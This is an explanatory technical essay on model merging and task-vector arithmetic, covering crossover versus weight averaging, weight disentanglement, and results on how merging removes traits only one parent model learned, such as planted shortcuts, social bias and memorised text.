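Var(X) = E[m²] + E[(1 − m)²] = 1/2 + 2V

Cov(X, Y) = r × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = r/2

correlation = (r/2) / (1/2 + 2V) = r / (1 + 4V)

For averaging, V = 0 and the correlation stays at r. For crossover, m is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so V = 1/4 and the correlation falls to r/2, as one generation of random mating halves the association between unlinked loci. If Yun's algorithm had drawn a fresh coefficient between 0 and 1 for every weight, V would be 1/12 and the correlation would fall to 0.75r. If X and Y depended on the same weight, they would share its coefficient and the correlation would not fall. So crossover can distinguish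 traits that depend on the same weight from traits that depend on separate weights, at least in this simple case.

### Traits that depend on many weights

Real traits almost certainly depend on many more weights than one. Suppose that X depends equally on n weights and Y on n others, and that training changed all the weights in each set together, so that a parent with a large change in one has a large change in the rest. Each round of crossover then halves the covariance between any two different weights, which also halves the covariance between X and Y. But most of the variance of X comes from covariances among its own n weights, and crossover halves those too. After t rounds,

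correlation = r × n × 2^−t / (1 + (n − 1) × 2^−t)

The table gives the share of the original correlation that remains.

| Weights per trait | After 1 round | After 7 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 99% | 44% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 91% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 49% |

With 100 weights per trait, one round leaves a correlation of 0.99r, because the child takes roughly half of each set from each parent and ends up close to their average on both traits. Fisher made the same point about height, where particulate inheritance of many small factors looks like blending at first. Seven rounds leave 0.44r and ten leave 0.09r. With n weights per trait, halving the correlation takes about log₂(n) rounds.

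With n = 100, seven rounds reduce the variance of each trait to 1.8% of its original value. The remaining models behave almost alike, so an experimenter would need very precise tests to detect any correlation between traits.

The results for DARE suggest that n is large, at least for some abilities. Without its rescaling step, DARE is a crossover between a fine-tuned model and its starting model, because each weight takes its value from one or the other. With rescaling, abilities usually survive when DARE removes 90% of the changes made by fine-tuning, which would be rare if each ability depended on only a few weights. Narrow behavioural traits could depend on fewer weights.

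Copying larger blocks would reduce the correlation faster, but someone would have to know where to divide the weights. If all the weights for X were in one block and all those for Y in another, a single round would reduce the correlation to r/2, however large n was.

### Crossover with a movable split point

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) presents M2N2, a merging method that searches for places to split the models' weights. It treats a model's weights as one long list and picks a random split point and a random mixing ratio. If the child is 80% parent A before the split, it is 20% parent A after it. At a ratio of 0 or 1, the child copies one part whole from each parent, much like a chromosome produced by a single crossover. At any other ratio, both parts are blends, made with SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.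 Weights that are close together in the list usually fall on the same side of the split, as neighbouring loci usually stay together. Good children join the archive of possible parents, so the cuts accumulate over many merges.

The team merged a model specialized in mathematics with one specialized in tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Every search method had 1,000 evaluations, and the scores are averages over three runs.

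| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| M2N2 without the split point | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 |
| Search over one coefficient per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

The split point added 2.3 points to the average, all from mathematics. The gain is modest given standard deviations between runs of 0.6 with the split point and 1.3 without it. M2N2's retention (a trait's strength in the merged model divided by its strength in the parent that carried it) was 98% for the shopping skill and 54% for mathematics.

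This is the closest that the evolutionary-merging work described here comes to recombination, but it was not a breeding test. The two skills began in different parents and the aim was to combine them, so the experiment could not show whether crossover separates traits that occur together in one parent. The program also kept only models that scored well, whereas Conner deliberately relaxed selection on his radishes.

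### Repeated merging uses up the differences

A breeding test needs many rounds, and the parents must still differ in each one, but populations of merged models tend to become uniform. In the experiment with mathematics and shopping, the ordinary genetic algorithm started from the same two specialists, and its whole archive collapsed onto a single solution. Similarly, when the team evolved small classifiers of handwritten digits from random weights, a genetic algorithm with crossover did better at first than one without it, but settled sooner on a worse solution.

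M2N2 counters this in two ways. It splits the credit for each question among the models, so a model scores higher by answering questions that few others can. It also picks a second parent that does well where the first does badly. Because the ordinary algorithm also discarded low scorers, its collapse can't be attributed to blending alone.

Hu and colleagues observed the same tendency when they repeatedly merged three models and kept the best. Kinship between partners was close to zero in the first round and between 0.57 and 0.95 in the next two. The best average score rose from 66.84 in the first round to 68.72 in the second, then fell to 68.59 in the third. Merging with a more distant partner (kinship 0.24) raised it slightly, to 69.06. *EvoGM* (2026) also starts each new round from the best merged models of the previous one, so it may face the same problem.

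Repeated merging can reduce accuracy, not just stall its improvement. Gilestro followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations, each learning one new skill per generation. When the lineages merged with one another every generation, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27, while lineages that never merged reached 0.80. Lineages that merged with their own ancestors from three generations earlier reached 0.66. Loss of diversity is probably not the main reason for the decline. Gilestro attributes the damage from each merge to conflicting answer conventions, such as "yes/no" in one task and "1/2" in another, but moving that conflict earlier or later did not change when accuracy collapsed. The study used only three training seeds.

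The populations of models were also far smaller than Conner's populations of radishes. Abrantes and colleagues used 15 models in their language-model experiment, and Gilestro used three lineages. Even with thousands of models, repeated averaging would use up the variation that a breeding test depends on and leave the correlation unchanged.

### When averaging does separate two traits

An averaged model may still keep one trait and lose another. In that case one of the assumptions behind the calculation must have failed.

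The parents may not have been chosen at random. Suppose an experimenter averages a warm, sycophantic model with one that is equally warm but not sycophantic. The child has all the warmth and half the sycophancy. The traits separated because the experimenter chose a parent in which they were already separate, which is closer to the selective breeding of white campion than to Conner's random mating.

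Alternatively, the traits may respond nonlinearly to the weights. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its starting model halves the task vector, which can reduce sycophancy below a threshold while leaving much of the warmth. Averaging then separates the traits without shuffling anything, even if they share their entire mechanism.

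## When can weight arithmetic change one trait and leave another alone?

Averaging only mixes what the parent models have, but task arithmetic also allows subtraction. If the effects of task vectors add up, two vectors are enough to change one trait alone, as long as they don't affect the two traits in the same proportion. In real networks the effects add up only approximately, and a successful separation does not prove that the traits have separate mechanisms.

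### A linear example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that adding task vector A to a model raises trait 1 by 1 and trait 2 by 1, while adding B raises trait 1 by 1 and trait 2 by only 0.2. To raise trait 1 by 1 and leave trait 2 alone, the coefficients a and b must satisfy

a + b = 1

a + 0.2 × b = 0

The solution is a = −0.25 and b = 1.25, so the new model is θ_start − 0.25A + 1.25B. Subtracting a little of A cancels the small rise in trait 2 from B. An average of A and B has no negative coefficients, so it always raises trait 2 by at least 0.2 for each unit of trait 1.

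If B raised both traits by 2, or both by 0.5, no combination would work, because A and B would affect the traits in the same proportion. If the proportions were merely close, a combination would exist but would be sensitive to small errors. For example, if B raised trait 2 by 0.9, the solution would be −9A + 10B. If the true figure were 0.95, this combination would raise trait 2 by 0.5 instead of leaving it unchanged. In the original example, the same error of 0.05 would raise it by only 0.06.

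With a free choice of weight changes, there is a simple formula for the cost of a separation. Let g₁ be the gradient of trait 1, a list of how fast the trait rises as each weight rises, and let g₂ be the gradient of trait 2. The shortest weight change that raises trait 1 by 1 points along g₁ and has length 1/‖g₁‖. If trait 2 has to stay fixed, the change must be at right angles to g₂, so only the part of g₁ at right angles to g₂ is any use. That part has length ‖g₁‖ × sin φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients, which gives

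shortest change = 1 / (‖g₁‖ × sin φ)

When the two traits' gradients are at 90 degrees, keeping trait 2 fixed doesn't require a longer weight change. At 30 degrees the change has to be twice as long, at about 6 degrees ten times as long, and at 0 degrees no change can separate the traits. In a model with billions of weights, two gradients will hardly ever point in exactly the same direction, so in theory a change that separates the traits almost always exists. But gradients describe a network well only near its current weights, and a change ten times as long may go far beyond that region.

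### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a formal definition of arithmetic without side effects. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, τ_t its task vector and α_t the coefficient on that vector. A network f has weight disentanglement for T tasks if, for every input x,

f(x; θ_start + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

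where each g_t is zero outside D_t, and g₀ is zero on every task's inputs. On inputs from task 1, then, the merged model gives the same output as a model with only task 1's vector. On inputs from none of the tasks, it gives the same output as the starting model.

For two tasks, the disentanglement error measures how far a network falls short of this:

error(α₁, α₂) = Σ over t = 1, 2 of the average over task t's inputs of dist( f(x; θ_start + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ_start + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) )

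In a classification task, the distance is 1 if the two models give different labels and 0 if they agree. In CLIP, the error was small near the starting weights and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. The measure does not reflect how well a task vector works, so one that works badly can still be perfectly disentangled.

The definition also assumes that the tasks' inputs don't overlap. That is reasonable for photographs of cars and handwritten digits, but many behavioural traits appear on the same inputs. For example, a chatbot's response to a bad poem can be both warm and sycophantic. Weight disentanglement could keep a change to the model's poetry feedback from affecting its arithmetic, but it would not separate the warmth of that feedback from the flattery.

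Work on traits often sets a lower standard. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) aims to find weight changes for traits such as good or evil without fine-tuning. Adding a trait's vector should strengthen the trait, subtracting it should weaken the trait, and adding two traits' vectors should strengthen both. In the linear example, using B as the vector for trait 1 and A as the vector for trait 2 would pass all these tests, even though each vector changes both traits.

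### Why linearised models show more of it

Linearising a network means replacing it with its straight-line approximation around the starting weights:

f_lin(x; θ_start + τ) = f(x; θ_start) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_start)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The output can still depend on the input in a complicated way, but the effects of several task vectors now simply add up.

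In an ordinary network, vectors A and B can also interact. Suppose the output on A's inputs is w₁ × (1 + w₂), with both weights starting at 0. Vector A sets w₁ to 1, and B sets w₂ to 1. B alone leaves the output at 0, A alone raises it to 1, and the two together raise it to 2. The linearised version of this network is w₁, so B has no effect on its output, with or without A.

Linearising removes only the interactions, so B could still directly affect the model's output on A's inputs. That effect disappears only if τ_B · ∇f(x) is zero for every one of those inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found signs that linearised CLIP comes close to meeting this condition. The components it used to classify aerial photographs were much more active on those photographs than on pictures of cars.

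Some researchers had suspected that ordinary networks stay nearly linear during fine-tuning because their weights move so little. To test this, the team put ordinary task vectors into linearised networks, and also fine-tuned linearised networks directly. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for the smallest CLIP model on eight image-classification tasks. For subtraction, the team chose the coefficient that most reduced accuracy on the unwanted task while keeping 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet.

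| Model | Accuracy after adding all eight vectors | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Accuracy on the subtracted task | ImageNet accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4 | – | 48.4 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary vectors in a linearised network | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 | 60.3 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 | 60.8 |

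Vectors from ordinary fine-tuning scored much lower on addition in the linearised network, so that fine-tuning had not been linear. But the linearised network kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy after addition, and subtracting a task reduced accuracy on that task more. Directly fine-tuning the linearised network recovered the lost accuracy. On the addition test, the advantage of linearised fine-tuning was smaller in larger models. The largest CLIP model scored 85.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 88.5% with linearised fine-tuning.

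### Where disentanglement comes from, and how to train for it

Pre-training seems necessary. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised networks of the same design, the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy. Adding their task vectors produced a model with 5.5% accuracy, hardly better than the untrained network's 5.3%.

*Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) also found disentanglement after several other kinds of pre-training. Larger models had more of it, and models that had learned from unlabelled images had less. The benefit for merging was modest. It takes much less computation to leave the pre-trained network unchanged and train only a final classification layer for each task. The best merges beat that method by only two or three points, or not at all, and they used at most 15% of each task vector.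 A merged model can therefore score well on every task even when the task vectors contribute very little.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of weight disentanglement in the network's internal features. They prove that two tasks are disentangled if they depend on entirely different features and the linear approximation holds. If the tasks share a feature, one task's vector will usually change it and so change the other task's outputs. They accept that tasks rarely have completely separate features in practice. The theorem also runs in only one direction, so disentanglement doesn't imply that two tasks use separate features.

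Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning. If ΔW is the table of changes to one layer's weights, the penalty is

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

It is smallest when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to one another and have length 1. In their tests, this also made the vectors of different tasks closer to orthogonal. Orthogonality helps only indirectly, because the product that has to be zero is between one task's vector and the gradient on the other task's inputs. The proof links the two with an argument that the gradient on a task's inputs points roughly along that task's own vector.

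OrthoReg raised the merged accuracy of the smallest CLIP model from 70.3% to 73.4%, and the share of single-task accuracy kept after merging from 77.6% to 93.9%. The second increase overstates the benefit. Dividing merged accuracy by the share kept suggests that the separate models averaged about 91% without OrthoReg's penalty and only about 78% with it, so much of the increase in the share came from starting with less accurate single-task models.

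Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalise the interference itself. In a linearised network, adding α × τ_B shifts the outputs on A's inputs by an average squared amount of

drift = α² × τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B

G_A is a table that summarises how sensitive the outputs on A's inputs are to each pair of weights. Whoever holds A's data can compute the table once and share it instead of the data. The full table would have a row and a column for every weight, so the method uses a compressed approximation.

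For the smallest CLIP model, plain addition of all eight vectors gave 85.8% accuracy with the penalty and 76.7% without it, compared with 90.9% for the separate models. The penalty helped less on six language tasks with T5-base, raising accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%, still well below the 85.9% of the separate models. In the CLIP model, subtraction lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 3.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.4%.

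A developer might use such a penalty to break an unwanted coupling between traits. It is less useful for finding out why the traits were coupled, because the penalty itself pushes their effects apart.

### When the two tasks are related

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, worked out how the relation between two tasks limits what weight arithmetic can do, without assuming a linear network. Their theorems cover a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with only one layer and one attention head, the component that decides how much each part of the input counts. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a sequence of tokens. Each task has its own pattern, a vector μ of length 1, and the answer depends on whether μ or its opposite, −μ, appears more often in the sequence. Other tokens don't affect the answer.

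The similarity of two tasks is α = μ₁ · μ₂, which runs from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues call tasks irrelevant when α is 0, aligned when it is positive and contradictory when it is negative. They add the first task vector in full and the second with a coefficient λ:

θ_new = θ_start + τ₁ + λ × τ₂

The next question is which values of λ make the model good at both tasks, and which make it good at task 1 but bad at task 2.

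| Tasks | Good at both | Good at task 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (α = 0) | λ of about 1 or more | λ of 0 or less |
| Aligned (α > 0) | λ of about 1 − α or more | A small λ, 0 or above, and only if α is well below 1 |
| Contradictory (α < 0) | No suitable λ | A negative λ within limits |

In every case, the magnitude of λ must not be too large, or errors on task 1 build up. Aligned tasks need less of the second vector because the first already helps with the second task. For the same reason, it is hard to make a model good at only one of them. Even in this theory, however, tasks with some overlap can be separated if they are only weakly aligned.

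The team tested these predictions with a pre-trained image model on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. In both tasks, the model had to classify digits as odd or even. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In task 2, 50% of odd digits were red for the irrelevant pair, 90% for the aligned pair and 5% for the contradictory pair, and in each case the same percentage of even digits was green. The team estimated how similar the tasks in each pair were from the outputs of the fine-tuned models. Brackets show the difference, in percentage points, from separately fine-tuned models.

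| Tasks (estimated similarity) | Aim | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (0.164) | Good at both | 1.4 | 91.83% (−3.06) | 88.40% (−5.65) |
| Irrelevant (0.164) | Good at task 1 only | −0.6 | 95.02% (−0.56) | 50.34% (−45.24) |
| Aligned (0.891) | Good at both | 0.2 | 95.62% (0.00) | 92.46% (−3.23) |
| Aligned (0.891) | Good at task 1 only | 0.0 | 95.20% (−0.42) | 90.51% (−5.18) |
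| Contradictory (−0.849) | Good at both | 0.6 | 79.54% (−16.70) | 62.52% (−33.72) |
| Contradictory (−0.849) | Good at task 1 only | −1.0 | 94.21% (−0.61) | 4.97% (−89.85) |

These results fit the theorems. With irrelevant tasks, negation cut accuracy on task 2 to 50.34%, no better than guessing, and barely lowered accuracy on task 1. With aligned tasks, no negative coefficient did better than leaving out the second vector, and accuracy on task 2 stayed at 90.51%.

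But a simple calculation suggests that subtraction may have done little even where it seemed to succeed. A model that ignores the shape of the digit and calls every red digit odd would score 95% on task 1. On task 2 it would score 50% for the irrelevant pair, 90% for the aligned pair and 5% for the contradictory pair. These scores almost exactly match the three "task 1 only" rows. Task 1's vector might have taught the model mainly this colour rule, in which case the model would fail the irrelevant and contradictory versions of task 2 without any subtraction. Li and colleagues report that any λ of 0 or less was enough for irrelevant tasks, and at 0 the second vector has no effect. On this reading, the aligned tasks are hard to separate because the same mechanism, the colour rule, works on both.

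Another of their tests shows more clearly what a negative coefficient can do. The target was a third version of the odd-or-even task, similar to the first and contrary to the second. The best combination added 1.2 times the first task's vector and subtracted 0.6 times the second's. It scored 91.74%, compared with 88.10% for the first fine-tuned model alone and 92.21% for a model fine-tuned on the target itself.

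The team also tried subtraction on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector made from the first Harry Potter book alone. A score for how closely the model's text matched the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With a LoRA adapter, it fell by 36%, 24% and 14%.

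The data used to make the subtracted vector did not include the second Harry Potter book, so the model can't have linked the two books by learning both in that training run. The model probably uses some of the same components for both books, such as those for the characters' names or the author's style. But some of the loss must be general damage, because the model also got worse on the Austen novel.

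### What success and failure can mean

If arithmetic does change one trait alone, the effects of the weight changes on the two traits were not proportional, or not linear. The traits may still share a mechanism. Suppose that

warmth = w₁ + w₂

sycophancy = w₁ − w₂

Raising both weights by 0.5 raises warmth by 1 and leaves sycophancy unchanged, although both traits depend on exactly the same weights.

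Adding a second vector can also hide a coupling between traits. Suppose vector A makes a model warmer and more sycophantic through a single mechanism, while vector C makes it correct users' mistakes. Adding both could produce a warm model that isn't sycophantic, but A's mechanism would still promote both traits, with C counteracting the sycophancy. This might satisfy a developer who only wants a better chatbot, though the sycophancy could return in situations where C's training has no influence.

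Failure to separate two traits is also ambiguous, partly because it can result from the choice of parent models. Suppose warmth and sycophancy depend on separate weights, but every available model learned from conversations in which the warm replies were also the flattering ones. Their task vectors might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), in which case neither averaging nor subtraction can separate the traits. The arithmetic fails as it would if the traits shared a mechanism, even though the coupling comes entirely from shared training history. Adding one parent trained on warm but honest replies would be enough to separate them.

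The parent models may also have left the loss basin of their common starting model. Combining their weights may then produce a model so badly damaged that we can learn nothing from its traits about what causes them.

Even with well-chosen parents, weight arithmetic can fail because the effects of weight changes are nonlinear. CLIP's disentanglement error was already growing when the coefficients passed 1, so a combination like −9A + 10B might break the model even if it looks correct based on the effects of small changes. Checking whether half the combination has half the effect would reveal some of these cases.

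A failure to separate two traits is better evidence of a shared mechanism when the parent models' training data mixed the traits in very different proportions. For example, one model might learn from warm and flattering replies, another from warm and honest ones, and a third from cold and flattering ones. If warmth and sycophancy go together only because the training data paired them, the three task vectors should shift the traits in different ratios. If all three shift them in the same ratio, a shared mechanism is the more likely explanation.

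## Does merging remove a trait that only one parent learned?

Averaging usually weakens a trait that only one parent learned, often so much that the trait no longer shows, while abilities that all the parents share mostly survive. A developer can use this to remove a habit that one model picked up from its training data, but the habit's removal is little evidence of whether it shared a mechanism with the surviving abilities. The method also depends on the parents merging well, and even models trained from the same starting weights on the same data don't always merge well.

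### Shortcuts planted in film reviews

What seems to be the first direct test comes from Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether short film reviews were positive or negative. In each copy's training data they also planted a shortcut, a rule that gives the answer from artificial marker words in the review. If N is the negative marker and P the positive one, four of the rules were:

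- Single token: N means negative and P means positive.
- Ordered pair: N before P means negative, and P before N means positive.
- Token in context: the same as single token, but a third marker, C, must also be present.
- OR: the review contains two markers and counts as negative only if both are N.

About a sixth of the training reviews followed the rule, regardless of the opinion they expressed. A quarter of the others contained a random marker that did not affect the answer, so a model could not rely on the rule alone. Training continued until each copy classified over 95% of the marked test reviews as its rule required.

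Each model could now judge sentiment and follow a rule. These two traits went together because the model had learned both from a single dataset. All the models shared the sentiment skill, but each followed a different rule.

The team then interpolated linearly between the weights of the ordered-pair model and those of the token-in-context model. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high along the whole line and sometimes exceeded that of both parents. Near the middle, neither parent's rule worked. The same happened between the ordered-pair and single-token models, and in averages of three models.

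Having both parents learn a rule protects it during merging, even if the rule is artificial. The team tested this because sentiment skill might have survived only because it is sturdier than an artificial rule, for instance because pre-training supports it. They trained two models on the token-in-context rule, and also trained one on the ordered-pair rule and the other on the OR rule. When these models were merged, the shared rule survived with a small drop in accuracy, while the other two rules mostly disappeared.

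Averaging six models, each with its own shortcut, reduced accuracy on all the shortcuts to about chance. The averaged model also did slightly better on ordinary reviews than the individual models (p < 0.05). Training a single model on the combined data removed only a few of the shortcuts, probably because each shortcut still gave the right answer on its own marked reviews.

### The same behaviour by different routes

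The single-token model follows N and P whether or not C is present, so it scored perfectly on the token-in-context test, as did the token-in-context model. But interpolating partway between the two models lowered accuracy on the marked reviews.

Zaman and colleagues interpret this as one skill giving way to another, with almost no point at which both work. If they are right, both parents must produce a behaviour in compatible ways for the merged model to keep it. Two sycophantic models could have a less sycophantic average if they had learned to flatter in incompatible ways.

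The team also estimated which weights each ability depends on. They used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. To isolate a shortcut, they took 200 reviews and added markers that pointed to the wrong answer, so that only a model using the shortcut would give the label they were testing for. They then compared two pairs of models on a scale where 0 means the two models use entirely separate weights.

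| Pair of models | Overlap for sentiment | Overlap for the two shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Token in context and ordered pair | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Token in context and single token | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The paper concludes that similar weights govern shared knowledge and distinct sets of weights govern unshared knowledge. The difference is consistent with that conclusion, but 0.68 is far from showing that the sets are separate. Fisher information also doesn't show whether training increased or decreased each weight, which affects the average as much as which weights changed.

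### Dilution and a threshold

These experiments resemble a breeding test in one respect. A sentiment model and its shortcut went together because of the model's history, and mixing the model with others broke that association. Unlike breeding, though, the mixing worked by diluting the shortcut.

Suppose that parent i's task vector is the sum of a part s, which all k parents share, and a part uᵢ, which only that parent has. Then the average of the task vectors is

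s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k) / k

Averaging keeps the weight changes that all parents share at full strength, but it shrinks each parent's own changes to a half with two parents and to a sixth with six. If a rule's effect on accuracy were proportional to its weight changes, an average of two models would keep about half of each rule's advantage over chance. The rules kept less than that, so there is probably a threshold. Zaman and colleagues also suspect that the forgetting is closer to a sudden drop than a gradual decline.

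The threshold may come from the test itself. A marked review still expresses an opinion, which is unrelated to the markers. If the opinion outweighs a half-strength rule in most reviews, accuracy on the marked reviews falls to about chance even though half of the weight change remains. Interference from the other parent's changes could also contribute. Halving a single model's task vector, without adding a second parent, would help separate the two effects.

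Recombination passes on each genetic variant whole or not at all, whereas averaging weakens all of a parent's unshared traits together, whether or not they share a mechanism. Averaging separated a shortcut from sentiment skill only because the experimenters had already trained the other parents in the skill without that shortcut.

### Social bias and memorised text

For a more realistic test, Zaman and colleagues trained two BERT models to classify tweets. In one training set, men had written 80% of the tweets labeled positive and 20% of those labeled negative, with age balanced. The other set had the same imbalance between young and old authors, with gender balanced. The team measured bias both by how differently a model labels the two groups' tweets and by how much its rate of correct labels differs between the groups.

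| Model | Age: difference in labels | Age: difference in correct labels | Gender: difference in labels | Gender: difference in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased parent | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.081 |
| Merged | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Trained on both datasets | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 68% is the fall from 0.088 to 0.028. Accuracy hardly changed, dropping from 87.7% to 87.1% in the age test and from 87.2% to 86.7% in the gender test.

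The age and gender figures come from different merges, because the team chose the mixing proportions separately for each. The merge for age took 30% of its weights from the age-biased model and 70% from the gender-biased one. Plain dilution would leave about 30% of the age bias, and the merge kept 34% on the first measure and 32% on the second, so the age result looks like dilution with no threshold. The merge for gender took 60% from the gender-biased model and kept 39% and 53% of the gender bias. The merge for age probably kept more gender bias than the table shows, since most of it came from the gender-biased model.

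Joint training did much better here than with the shortcuts. Men wrote 80% of the positive tweets in one dataset and 50% in the other, which makes 65% in the combined set if the two are the same size. Pooling the data therefore weakened the bias before training began, but it left the shortcut rules as reliable as before.

Memorisation also fades gradually. The team fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 chunks of news text, with 1,000 chunks common to all three sets. They scored memorisation by comparing how likely a text is under the original GPT-2 and under the fine-tuned model. A score of 1 means no change from the original, and lower scores mean more memorisation.

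| Model | Text that one parent saw | Text that all parents saw |
|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tuned model, on its own text | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of two models | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Average of three | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on all three sets | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Text that all the parents had seen stayed memorised after merging, but text that only one parent had seen was memorised less as the number of parents grew. Zaman and colleagues note that memorisation was still stronger for the parents' training text than for text that no parent had seen. This is a concern for anyone hoping to protect private data by merging models.

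Later papers report similar results. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports that merging mostly preserves shared knowledge and can even enhance it, while unshared knowledge degrades quickly. Models trained one after another, each starting from the last, merged better than models trained in parallel, but merging still lost their unshared knowledge. In *MergeBench* (2025), which tests merges of specialised language models, the merged models were good at keeping the knowledge of the base model, which all their parents share. DARE, which makes random deletions, was worse at this.

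### Splitting the data so that each bias has one owner

If averaging removes what only one parent learned, a developer could split a dataset so that different models learn different unwanted traits, then merge the models to remove those traits. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on the alignment tax, the loss of knowledge and reasoning ability that can occur when developers train a model to follow instructions.

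The team first looked for the cause of the tax in Llama-2-7b. Neither filtering out low-quality examples nor mixing in text like that used for pre-training removed it. Early in training, the loss fell equally fast on the training examples and on held-out ones, but by the end it was falling almost 20 times as fast on the training examples. They inferred that by then the model had mostly stopped learning to follow instructions and was picking up quirks of the dataset.

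To remove the quirks, they divided 326,154 examples at random into four parts, trained a model on each part and averaged the four. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Code (HumanEval) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 18.50 | 49.74 | 42.78 | 17.68 | 25.83 |
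| Average of models that each saw all the data | 19.03 | 50.24 | 42.92 | 14.02 | 25.95 |
| Average of four models with separate data | 20.62 | 50.43 | 44.46 | 18.29 | 29.13 |

Across the nine tests in the study, the average of models with separate data beats the single model by 1.6 points. The average of models that each saw everything falls 0.3 points short of it. This is what dilution predicts, because models trained on the same data share its quirks and an average would keep them. (The models that saw everything did better on one of the two tests of following instructions, however.)

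The explanation for these scores is less certain than the scores themselves. Fu and colleagues argue that models trained on smaller datasets learn fewer quirks, so merging may not explain the whole effect. A random split also puts any widespread bias in all four parts of the data, so averaging the models should preserve it. Only the peculiarities of individual examples would be confined to one model. Grouping similar examples together should have done more to confine each bias to one model, but it worked no better than splitting at random.

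The team could not measure the biases directly, so they looked at mistakes on the knowledge test. Of the questions that at least one of the four models got wrong, all four missed 48.7%, and each model was the only one to miss between 3.3% and 4.8%. The merged model correctly answered most of the questions that only one parent had missed. This is consistent with merging removing individual biases, but a simple majority vote would correct the same mistakes, whatever their cause.

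### Mixing a chat model with its base model

A developer can also average a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Only the fine-tuned parent has the traits that fine-tuning added, wanted and unwanted, and averaging scales a single task vector.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this to repair overconfidence in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They found that instruction tuning raised this error in every Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 model they examined. On one set of hard science questions, the models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy.

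The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B. The team mixed the weights mainly with SLERP, but linear interpolation gave similar results. The knowledge test is MMLU-Pro, and the last column shows scores on ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores mean safer output.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Follows instructions (%) | Accuracy on knowledge test (%) | Calibration error on knowledge test | Safety score |
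|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 19.4 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 43.3 |
| 70% | 55.5 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 54.6 |
| 90% | 76.2 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 58.2 |
| 100% | 77.1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 86.4 |

At 50%, the merged model is more accurate than both parents and has half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned one. The Llama-3.1-8B results are similar. A merge with a 70% share of the tuned model scored 33.0% on the science questions, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model.

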